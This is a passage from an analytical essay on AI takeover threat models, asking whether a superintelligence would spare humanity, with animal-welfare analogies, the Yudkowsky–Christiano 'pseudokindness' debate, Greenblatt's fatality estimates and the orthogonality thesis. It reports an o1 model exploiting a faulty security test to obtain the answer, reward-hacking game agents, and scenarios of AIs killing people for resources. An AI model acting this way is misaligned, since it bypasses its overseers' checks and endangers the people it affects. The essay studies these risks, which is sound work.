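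Hostility is a distant third among the reasons humans harm animals. The government of Tasmania paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupials that looked a little like wolves, and the species died out, but even there the motive was to protect sheep. Farmers also kill vast numbers of insects, perhaps more than all the other animals humans kill put together, and they do it to protect their crops rather than out of hostility.

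Judging by this record, a weaker species is in less danger from hatred than from being useful or living on land that someone wants. Being useful can make a species numerous without making its members' lives good, as with chickens, which are the most common birds on Earth but live lives that hardly anyone would choose.

Animals can also stop being useful to humans. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and lorries replaced them. Harari suggests that people could lose their usefulness too. He argues that twentieth-century governments, including dictatorships, paid for the health and education of the masses because they needed soldiers and workers, and he fears that elites will lose interest once machines can do both jobs.

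### Whales and national parks

Humans also protect animals. Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season. The pause is still in force, though Norway and Japan hunt commercially outside it. Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic have since recovered from a low of about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000.

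The 1982 vote to pause commercial whaling is good evidence that a powerful species can restrain itself, but it would be stronger evidence if people had given up something they still badly wanted. By then whalers had already killed most of the whales worth hunting, and other products had replaced whale oil. Some of the countries that voted for the pause wanted the whales to recover so that hunting could resume.

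According to the *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from the UN Environment Programme's conservation centre and its partners, protected and conserved areas cover 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean. Governments have promised to raise both figures to 30% by 2030. Some of these areas get little protection in practice, and many allow fishing, logging or grazing.

### How much humans spend on other species

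A common example of pseudokindness is a mind that spends one millionth of its resources on weaker agents. We could estimate whether humans give other species that much.

Deutz and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Financing Nature* that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019. The world's total output that year was about $87 trillion.

- One millionth of $87 trillion is $87 million.
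- $124 billion to $143 billion is about 0.14% to 0.16% of $87 trillion.
- That is roughly 1,400 to 1,600 parts in a million.

So humans spend well over a thousand times the minimum that some people hope for from an AI.

Much of this money serves human purposes, though nobody has sorted it by motive. About $27 billion, a fifth of the total, went on natural infrastructure, such as forests that keep a city's water clean. Governments supplied another $75 billion or so through budgets and taxes, much of it for parks and landscapes that people visit and enjoy. Charities and foundations gave between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion. This part probably comes closest to concern for animals themselves, although donors favor species such as pandas over species such as eels. These donations alone come to between 20 and 40 parts per million of world GDP.

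This should encourage anyone who doubts that a powerful species would give weaker ones anything. But *Financing Nature* also estimated that governments spent between $274 billion and $542 billion in the same year, two to four times the conservation budget, on subsidies that harm biodiversity, such as support for damaging kinds of farming and fishing. A man may give to a badger charity every month and also make his living by building houses where badgers live. How the badgers fare depends on his job as well as his donations. Similarly, a mind that gave us a millionth of its resources could still ruin us through its use of the rest.

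### How people rank humans and animals

These choices partly reflect what people think animals are worth. Caviola's *The Psychology of Speciesism* describes a questionnaire he developed with Jim Everett and Nadira Faber to measure how much a person discriminates by species. Respondents say, for example, whether they agree that animals always count for less than humans. Across five studies, scores varied widely between people, and they were fairly stable when the same people answered again four weeks later. Men scored higher than women, but age and education made no difference.

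People who scored high on speciesism were more likely to support a charity for dogs than one for pigs, and more willing to give time to homeless people than to a campaign for chimpanzees' rights. They also scored higher on measures of racism, sexism and homophobia. This correlation suggests that people who accept one hierarchy tend to accept others, but it doesn't settle whether speciesism is wrong, which Bernard Williams and his critics disputed.

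Caviola and his colleagues also found that beliefs about intelligence and suffering, which people often give as reasons for favouring humans, explained only a small part of people's choices. Participants thought dogs and pigs were about equally intelligent and still preferred to help dogs. They would rather help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even when they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and more capable of suffering.

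*Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly in six studies with 2,217 participants. Most put humans first even when told that the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they cared more about those capacities in animals than in humans. If a superintelligence favored its own kind in the same way, human intelligence might win us some consideration but not equal treatment.

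Many participants also judged that members of *any* species should put their own kind first, while others thought humans were worth more in an absolute sense. The first group accept the symmetry in Williams's story, so to be consistent they should expect aliens to favour aliens.

Children favor humans less strongly than adults do. The comparison that Nautilus described comes from *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021). In two studies with 622 participants, adults and children aged five to nine chose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, with different numbers in each group. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one person, while almost all the adults would save the person.

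Wilks and colleagues conclude that the belief that humans matter far more than other animals develops late, and that people probably learn it from those around them. But five-year-olds may understand less clearly than adults what a human death means. Choices in imaginary emergencies may also not predict behaviour, since many of the children who would save ten pigs presumably eat pork. If the researchers are right, people learn to rank humans far above other animals by growing up among humans, and a different upbringing might teach them something else.

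Harari's history of attitudes to animals supports the same conclusion. *Talk to the Animals* (2017), a post on the blog Capitalist Imperialist Pig, summarises his account. Our foraging ancestors probably thought that animals, trees and even rocks had feelings. Farming, and the religions that came with it, lowered the standing of animals, and in recent years more people have begun to criticise factory farming. Harari also says that our brains have not changed since the Stone Age. If he is right on both points, attitudes to animals got worse and then began to improve without any change in innate intelligence. A cleverer mind might therefore be kinder or crueller than we are.

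### What carries over to aliens and AIs

Some of this record reflects our descent from meat eaters. An AI doesn't eat, and aliens might descend from plant eaters, so the 80 billion slaughtered animals are a poor guide to how either would treat us. They might still have other uses for us, or for the materials we are made of.

Harm that humans cause animals as a side effect carries over better to aliens and AIs, because it doesn't depend on appetite or cruelty. A powerful agent can cause such harm just by pursuing a goal that interferes with another creature's life. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society to pursue its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing us. Russell replies that it might understand them and still not treat them as problems. Humans show that this is possible, since most people who buy cheap chicken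 have some idea of how the bird lived.

Our position also differs from that of chickens, which didn't design farmers and can't ask them to stop. People are designing AIs and could argue or bargain with them, though it's uncertain how much this would help. Carlsmith adds that our control over how we build AIs may not be enough to get the results we want, and bargaining works best when both sides have something to offer.

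Humans may be kind to animals partly because we evolved to look after helpless babies, and that care easily extends to puppies. An AI has no such ancestry, and aliens might not either, which is a reason to expect less kindness from them. Developers who want an AI to feel anything similar will have to build it in, or hope that the AI learns it from us.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that a stronger creature will return our affection. The environmental activist Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting them and telling the camera he would die for them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but a man who helped clear up the site said Treadwell had acted as if they were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith says AIs will be the reverse, nonhuman creatures in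 human costumes, because developers will have trained them to seem human.

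## Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

Some people expect a superintelligence to spare us because it will have so much else to use. The Earth is tiny compared with the Sun, which is only one star in a vast galaxy. A builder digs up a hedgehog's field because land is scarce, but a superintelligence with a galaxy to build in could leave one small planet alone and lose very little. Effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as they can, often argue this way.

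The argument doesn't depend on humans being special, since it implies that ants would survive too. It doesn't depend on the superintelligence being kind either. If the argument is sound, people can expect to survive a superintelligence without believing that they matter to anyone else.

### The price of sunlight

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out what a superintelligence would give up by sparing the Earth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, republished his Twitter thread as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that catches all its light. The Earth would then get only waste heat, so the superintelligence would have to leave a hole in the shell to keep the planet habitable.

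Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it has travelled as far as the Earth, it covers an imaginary sphere whose radius, *d*, is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, about 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. That sphere has an area of 4π*d*². The Earth blocks a disc with the Earth's own radius, *r*, about 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres, and an area of π*r*². So the Earth's share of the light is

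π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *r*² ÷ 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Earth's share of the Sun's light is the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion, the fortune that Yudkowsky gives for the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to you on request, though he would spend it on an expensive biscuit if he wanted one. Yudkowsky argues that what Arnault buys depends almost entirely on what he wants, rather than on how small the price is next to his fortune.

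Random generosity would not help either. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion things. There are far more possible things than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing. Similarly, a superintelligence could leave a hole anywhere in its shell, so it would need some reason to leave one facing Earth.

Yudkowsky adds that if the superintelligence did care about us, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. The Earth receives roughly 200,000 times as much from the Sun. A superintelligence could therefore keep us alive with a tiny fraction of that sunlight, but unless it cared about us it would have no reason to, however many stars it had.

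The comparison with Arnault is unfair to the optimist in one way. Earth already has its sunlight, so a superintelligence that took it would be more like a billionaire stealing $77 from a stranger than one refusing to give her $77. Billionaires rarely steal from strangers, but the law, their reputations and their consciences restrain them, and a superintelligence that had overpowered everyone would have at most a conscience to restrain it.

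### Whether Earth could pay for it

Perhaps we could trade for the sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
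|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Ricardo compared trading with a neighbour to leaving the neighbour alone, and did not consider seizing the neighbour's land. His argument therefore does not show that a superintelligence would rather trade with us than destroy us, as some people conclude. Horses could still pull after tractors replaced them, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and many were slaughtered for glue. To keep our sunlight through trade, we would have to use it to make something that the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if we could.

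*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives examples of stronger animals that spare weaker ones because they are useful. Wolves leave young baboons alone, probably because baboons help them find rodents, and humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops. So a great difference in power need not lead to slaughter. But we protect bees partly because we have no cheap machine that pollinates orchards. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a sufficiently capable AI could take us apart and use our atoms to build a better trading partner.

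### What it would gain by killing us

Soares's post considers an AI that is completely indifferent to us. He argues that it could mine asteroids and burn forests too, and that it would burn a forest if the forest held more energy than it took to collect. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of solar panels collects in a day. The AI would also have a motive to kill us, he says, because people who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could be a real rival. He thinks that killing us would be easier than watching us all forever.

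Paul Christiano replied that Soares should quantify what an AI would gain by killing us. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people by accident, which Christiano considers a more plausible threat than a Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month. If the resources within its reach dwindle over billions of years, as the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, a month's delay would lose it less than one part in ten billion of them. Christiano also thought that an advanced civilisation could guard against human mischief using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

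With so little at stake for the AI, a faint wish to keep us alive would outweigh the gain from killing us, and a faint wish to be rid of us would outweigh any reason to leave us alone. So Christiano thought the real question was whether an AI would care about us even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

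Soares answered that he meant his post only to explain why an indifferent AI would kill us. Whether an AI would be indifferent is a separate question, and he thinks making one care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano made a fuller case for pseudokindness in reply to Soares's puppet-show parable. He called it kindness and measured it by the share of resources an agent would devote to it. Soares renamed it because the ordinary word suggests much more. A person is pseudokind to cows if she wants the actual cows to get what *they* want, even if she would sacrifice very little for them. Wanting the countryside to contain attractive cows is not enough.

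The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed.
2. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker agents want.
3. So we need a good argument before we can be nearly certain that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

The second step is hard to check, because much of the money people spend on conservation serves people. But it has a lot of room for error, since a trillionth is a million times smaller than a millionth. Christiano's conclusion is also modest. He thought that if AIs took over, there was about a 50% chance they would kill billions of people, which he called unacceptable. He was objecting to Yudkowsky and Soares's much greater confidence that everyone would die.

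He then answered several arguments that AIs would have no kindness at all. One is that developers don't know how to give an AI the values they want. He replied that kindness evolved in humans without anyone intending it, so it can arise unplanned.

Another argument against expecting kindness from AIs is that human kindness is a side effect of caring for babies and relatives. Christiano replied that training an AI has side effects too. Developers select AIs for doing things people like and for appearing kind, which seems at least as likely to produce some real kindness as anything in our evolutionary past. Humans can also tell weak strangers from powerful allies, and they still care a little about the strangers.

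Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as our need to trade favours and our inability to keep track of them exactly. He took the length of the list as a sign that kindness is rare. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. If there are ten separate ways to become kind, it isn't surprising that humans did, and other minds will have their own ways.

He conceded more to a different argument. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become cleverer. If kindness were a serious disadvantage, training would eventually remove it. But spending a trillionth of its resources on kindness would hardly ever make an AI do worse, so training might not remove that small amount.

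### How much one kind species proves

Some critics compare Christiano to a marksman who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole. They argue that humans ask whether other minds are kind because humans happen to be kind, and then treat themselves as evidence that other minds are. By the same reasoning, creatures that happened to love vanilla ice cream could conclude that AIs will probably love it too.

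Christiano agreed that this would be a fair objection to the ice cream. But every species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, wants to know whether the AI will kill them, so our own kindness is fair evidence about the answer.

Let *f* be the fraction of minds that are slightly kind, meaning they would give weak agents at least a trillionth of their resources. If we have no idea whether *f* is close to one or as small as one in a trillion, we might treat each power of ten in that range as equally likely. For example, *f* would be as likely to be between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between a tenth and one. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* prior. Its probability density is 1/(27.6 × *f*), where 27.6 is the natural logarithm of a trillion. The average value of *f* is then 1/27.6, or about 4%.

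Now suppose we pick one mind without regard to whether it is kind, and it turns out to be kind. This is 500 times more likely if half of all minds are kind than if one in a thousand is. So we multiply the probability density at each value of *f* by *f*, which cancels the 1/*f* in the prior and leaves every value between zero and one equally likely. The average value of *f* rises from 4% to 50%.

But if only kind species ask the question, whoever asks it is certain to be kind, whatever *f* is. We therefore learn nothing about *f* from finding that the asker is kind, and the average stays at 4%. There are also cases in between, where unkind species ask the question, but less often than kind ones.

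| Who asks whether other minds are kind | Average value of *f* after observing that we are kind |
|---|---|
| Kind and unkind species equally often | 50% |
| Kind species 10 times as often | 32% |
| Kind species 1,000 times as often | 14% |
| Only kind species | 4% |

Christiano's reply to the marksman objection amounts to saying that we are in or near the top row. This seems right for the question of whether an AI will kill its makers, because even the most ruthless species would have a selfish reason to ask it.

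The calculation also depends on AIs coming from the same pool of minds as humans. If they arise by a very different process, our kindness is weaker evidence about theirs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the processes are alike enough to share the same *f*, and that otherwise our kindness is no evidence about AIs. The estimate for AIs is then 20% of 50% plus 80% of 4%, or about 13%.

For a pessimist, this is a better reply to Christiano than insisting that kindness must be rare among minds in general. Even if someone started out 95% sure that only one mind in a trillion is kind, finding that a randomly chosen mind was kind would all but rule out that theory, because the theory implies a one-in-a-trillion chance of that result. Yudkowsky doesn't hold that view. According to Christiano, he puts the chance that an alien species is kind at perhaps 5%, and the chance for an AI produced by current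 methods at about zero. So the dispute is mainly about whether building an AI is enough like evolving a human. The two processes differ in important ways, though not enough to justify an estimate of exactly zero, and AIs also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so 20% may be too low.

### What kindness would do to us

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on what we want, in exactly the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But he thought most of the many ways to "satisfy" the weak wouldn't keep us alive and well.

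An AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid destroying themselves with them. It might have to decide what satisfying a baby's preferences involves, including whether to let the baby grow up. It might also exploit our inconsistency without meaning to. If people agreed to one small change after another, they could become something that would have horrified them at the start.

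He also doubted that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano attributed to them. He said he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend it on helping the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. So a fish that trusted in human generosity might get something it never wanted, because a mind can care about weaker creatures and still have its own ideas about what they should become.

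Christiano thought that normal people would notice if the creatures they were helping disliked the help, and would try something else. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One of its members hopes that the humans will leave the species alone, since humans have nothing to gain from murder and seem to care a little. Another is sure that the humans will remake the species' society so thoroughly that its members might as well be dead. Christiano thought the second was wrong about humans, because human ideas of helping usually include letting others run their own lives.

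This is persuasive about creatures that can complain. Someone worried about ruining their lives could leave them alone without a theory of what is good for them. It is less persuasive as a description of how humans have behaved, since missionaries and colonial officials often thought they were helping and didn't stop when people objected.

The exchange changed Soares's mind a little. He came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that a random unfriendly AI would keep humans alive and alter them to suit itself.

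Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suspected that humans who thought for long enough would lose interest in favouring weak agents merely because they already exist, and would prefer to spend the resources on better minds that could exist instead. If so, an AI that reflected on its values might lose whatever kindness it started with. Christiano did not believe that humans would discard 99% of their kindness this way, and he expected most people to find the claim implausible.

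In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith explains why some minds would think as Habryka describes. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible could find a better use for our atoms, as could a paperclip maker or the universalist aliens who would replace us with a larger population. Carlsmith thinks nice people differ from the utilitarian and the paperclip maker because they give other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. To them, an alien's wish not to die is a reason not to kill it, even if its atoms would make a lot of happy creatures.

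Carlsmith also suggests a kind of niceness that requires less than generosity. He imagines a group of humans who want only to make paperclips. They obey the law, pay for their materials and stack the boxes in their own back yards. If they became the richest group on Earth, they might eventually fill distant galaxies with paperclips, which Carlsmith would consider a catastrophic waste. But they would not kill their neighbours for the iron in their blood. An AI like this would leave us our sunlight because it belonged to us, even if the AI did not care about our welfare.

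This answers the complaint that satisfying the weak is complicated, since respecting someone's property requires much less understanding of her than making her happy does. It doesn't show that an AI would respect property. Carlsmith says he isn't claiming that many kinds of agent would arrive at this ethic, and he admits that it is hard to say what belongs to whom. That difficulty applies to sunlight, since people have never had to establish a legal claim to it.

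He also points out that conscious humans with different values would pose the same danger as the AIs in the story if they were willing to kill for resources. So someone can fear a paperclip-making AI without thinking that humans rank above AIs, just as someone can fear burglars without thinking that he ranks above them.

### Whether the fear is also a projection

Yann LeCun has complained that people project human ambitions onto machines. His complaint could apply to this whole debate, since building a shell of collectors around the Sun sounds like something an energy company would want to do.

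Yudkowsky's answer begins with the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pawns tenaciously though it has no greed, anger or pride. It searches for moves that lead to a win, and keeping pawns usually helps. Programmers could build a version that gave away a pawn whenever it was sure of winning, but that would take extra work. Stockfish illustrates Yampolskiy's reply to LeCun that a mind without human appetites may still seek resources because they are useful.

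A mind wouldn't have to be humanlike to take our sunlight, but not every mind would take it, because some goals are easy to complete. For example, an AI that only wanted to run one small greenhouse would have no use for a Dyson sphere.

One of Yudkowsky's replies is that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can solve very hard problems, and he thinks training an AI to do so makes it persistent. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had faced a computer-security test in which the machine it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the machine and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that persistence can carry over to situations the developers didn't plan, but weaker evidence that an AI will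 want unlimited resources, since o1 was still pursuing a small task with a definite end.

The reply about companies also depends on how people behave. AI developers compete with one another and will keep building more powerful systems as long as doing so is profitable. Relying on human behavior here is not anthropocentric, because humans are building the AIs. But the reply gives us no reason to expect aliens to build a Dyson sphere, since they may not have companies.

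He also argues that even a lazy mind might build an energetic one to do its work. He thinks an AI trained by current methods might have a hundred different drives, at least one of which could probably always use a little more energy.

That last argument closely resembles Christiano's. He thinks that a messy mind with many preferences will probably have at least one that is slightly kind. Yudkowsky thinks that it will probably have at least one that is never satisfied. Both could be right about the same mind, and our survival would then depend on how it settles conflicts between its preferences. It might divide its resources among them, and the kind preference would then get a tiny share, which is all we need. Or it might use each piece of matter for whichever preference that matter can best satisfy, and the kind preference might get nothing.

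### Estimates since 2025

Readers had the same argument in 2025 about Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AIs with the wrong values seized power. Like Christiano, he thought that sparing us would take very little of such AIs' resources, probably well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. He put the chance that they would have at least a small motive to spare us at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20%. Together these give a 68% chance that the motive would exist and succeed, which he rounded to 70%.

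Even without kindness, an AI might keep us alive because it expected aliens to give it something in return. That motive might still fail to protect us if the AI was too impatient to accept a delay, or if competition with other AIs made a delay too risky. The AI might also never get round to sparing us. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very small wishes unrelated to their other business.

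Greenblatt allowed for other causes of death as well. AIs might kill people in order to take over, or might actively want them dead or changed beyond recognition. His chances of extinction, if AIs do take over, were:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% |

This adds up to about 25%. When he included cases where only some people die, he expected about half of humanity to be killed. These are guesses from notes he called low-effort, but they show which steps his optimism depends on.

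He also argued that an AI might spare people without sparing the Earth. If it cared about us very slightly, it might boil the oceans and keep us in a shelter, or copy our minds into computers, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. So we could survive even if a superintelligence took all our sunlight.

In the discussion beneath the notes, one reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy peaches rather than devoting 1% of your larder to apples. Similarly, if an AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources is an entire galaxy, and it might have many uses for a galaxy that it prefers to keeping us alive. Another reader thought that setting aside a fixed share for a minor cause, however rich one becomes, was a human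 failure to take account of numbers, which a more advanced mind would be unlikely to share.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a little that doesn't disappear as one's resources grow. He pointed out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This is a good reply to the claim that such restraint comes from misunderstanding the numbers, since someone who refuses to commit murder for a galaxy may understand how big a galaxy is. But it also shows that his argument requires something closer to Carlsmith's niceness than to a faint preference for a universe with humans in it.

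John Clark Levin, writing on LessWrong in 2026, also thought Greenblatt expected too many outcomes in which AIs kill some people and spare the rest. He put the expected death toll after a takeover at about 89% of humanity. His main reason was that people would fight back if they saw the oceans begin to boil. They might win, but if they didn't, the AI would have a motive to exterminate them. To leave some people alive, the AI would have to be willing to kill billions through its construction projects but still care enough to disarm the survivors gently.

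He compared this to plane crashes. Most airline accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes have exactly the force needed to kill half the passengers, and he thought few superintelligences would have exactly the powers and intentions needed to kill half of humanity. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because a superintelligence, unlike a crash, might choose its victims. A hijacker, for example, may threaten everyone, kill a few and release the rest when he has what he wants.

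Levin's last argument applies to nearly all the calculations in this debate, since they assume an AI that carefully weighs what it would gain and lose. He notes that when AIs defy people today, it is usually because they are hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious character. A superintelligence in that condition might destroy us even if it greatly harmed itself by doing so and would have lost little by leaving us the sunlight.

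## Would a wiser mind's ethics favour humans?

Some people expect a superintelligence to treat us well because they think a cleverer mind would understand right and wrong better than we do. They can expect this without thinking that it would find humans fascinating or useful, or that humans rank above other creatures.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that if some moral questions have correct answers, and we find them by reasoning and weighing evidence, then a superintelligence should find them more reliably than we can. We could even ask it questions we can't answer ourselves, such as which of two futures we would prefer if we had longer to think and better memories.

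Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), takes seriously the hope that a superintelligence would be moral, but rejects it. In a summary of the article, Dung recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had colleagues whom the Nazis had dismissed, which gave them reasons to oppose the regime that were unrelated to intelligence. They were also all human, and a comparison between more and less clever humans is little evidence about a mind that never had human feelings.

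The whole argument runs:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. It would act on what it discovered.
4. So a superintelligence would behave well.

### Whether it would find the truth

The first step is moral realism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of the philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards it, while 26% favoured anti-realism. If the minority is right, a superintelligence would have no independent moral truths to discover. It could still become better at working out what its own values implied, but if it valued only paperclips, it would only get better at working out how to pursue them.

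Few philosophers now think that moral truths exist but nobody can know them. It's less clear that more intelligence would be enough to find them. Physicists can test a theory against an experiment, but moral philosophers mostly test theories against convictions about particular cases, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A superintelligence that started without such convictions would have nothing to test its theories against. One that started with ours might inherit our mistakes, though it would probably be better than we are at noticing when two convictions conflict.

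In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) allows that fully grasping moral facts may require some faculty that a very intelligent mind could lack. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning his life around this preference. Similarly, a mind could be very good at getting what it wants but fail to see some reasons for wanting something else.

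### Whether it would care

Even if it is true that our suffering matters, whether a mind that learns this will care depends partly on the mind. People who expect moral truths to move any mind that learns them may be making a mistake similar to one that Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes, saw in old science-fiction magazine covers. The covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky thought the artists had treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive.

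The orthogonality thesis extends this point to almost any combination of intelligence and goals. Bostrom says "almost" because a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay clever for long.

The thesis gets some support from Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have moral beliefs that moved it a little and some other desire that moved it much more. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming those moral beliefs, or be so unlike us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

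The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other. He points to psychopaths, whose moral failings seem to go along with failings in other kinds of thinking. If he is right, a system that learned enough to become generally intelligent would normally learn to respond to moral considerations as well, and that response would be hard to remove without damaging the rest. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that since humans can ask themselves whether their goals are worth having, a superintelligence should be able to do so too, and should notice that making paperclips for ever is not worthwhile.

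Dung replies that these arguments are about what a superintelligence could do, whereas the thesis is about what it would want. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following their advice. It might also be able to reconsider its goal, but if it wants only paperclips, reconsidering would probably lead to fewer of them, so it has no motive to.

People do change their goals after thinking about them, though. Aaronson has said that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people better. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This doesn't seem to describe people well. Hunger strikers still want food, but they want something else more, and they often arrived at that other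 goal by thinking. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that humans and AIs may simply differ because their goals come from different processes. Education can improve people by working on the sympathy and shame they already have, but Aaronson's point doesn't show what it would do for a mind with neither.

Another way to defend the third step is to argue that moral judgements motivate by themselves. On this view, called *moral internalism*, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise must feel at least some pull towards keeping it. *Externalists* think she could make the judgement and feel no such pull. Olle Häggström points out that if moral realism and a strong form of internalism are both true, and moral truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know what was right and therefore be motivated to do it.

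In the same survey, 41% of the specialists favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If their views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

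Dung grants the strong version anyway and argues that it still doesn't help. Internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice and be unmoved by it. They deny only that he is *really* making moral judgements, since he may be using "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. So if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung says this "is not comforting". Refusing to call what the superintelligence said a sincere moral judgement would not make it any less dangerous.

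*The domain of orthogonality* raises a subtler objection. If nobody can fully understand moral facts without being moved by them, then a mind that isn't moved lacks some understanding and will do badly at any goal that requires it. This would rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals, which makes the "almost" in the thesis more important. But making paperclips doesn't seem to require a full grasp of morality. Even an AI that wanted to manipulate people would only need to predict their moral judgments, which it could do without sharing them, as an atheist can predict what a bishop will say about baptism.

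There is also some evidence from how people build AI. Developers train many systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Dung points out that this method separates a system's skill from its target, because programmers can choose almost any reward and the system will become good at getting it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because that earned more points than playing as their designers intended. He concedes that nobody knows whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce the ability to do most real-world tasks. If it couldn't, general intelligence might require certain goals, or at least exclude others. Today's language models also learn from human writing before reinforcement learning, so they are exposed to moral ideas along with everything else, much as Railton imagines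 children are.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but people sometimes use it as a forecast. Yampolskiy, for example, says it shows that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. That is correct if "imply" means "guarantee", but most superintelligences could still be benevolent. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. This too leaves open which goals real developers are likely to produce. So neither the argument from knowledge nor the orthogonality thesis proves that a superintelligence would be good or bad.

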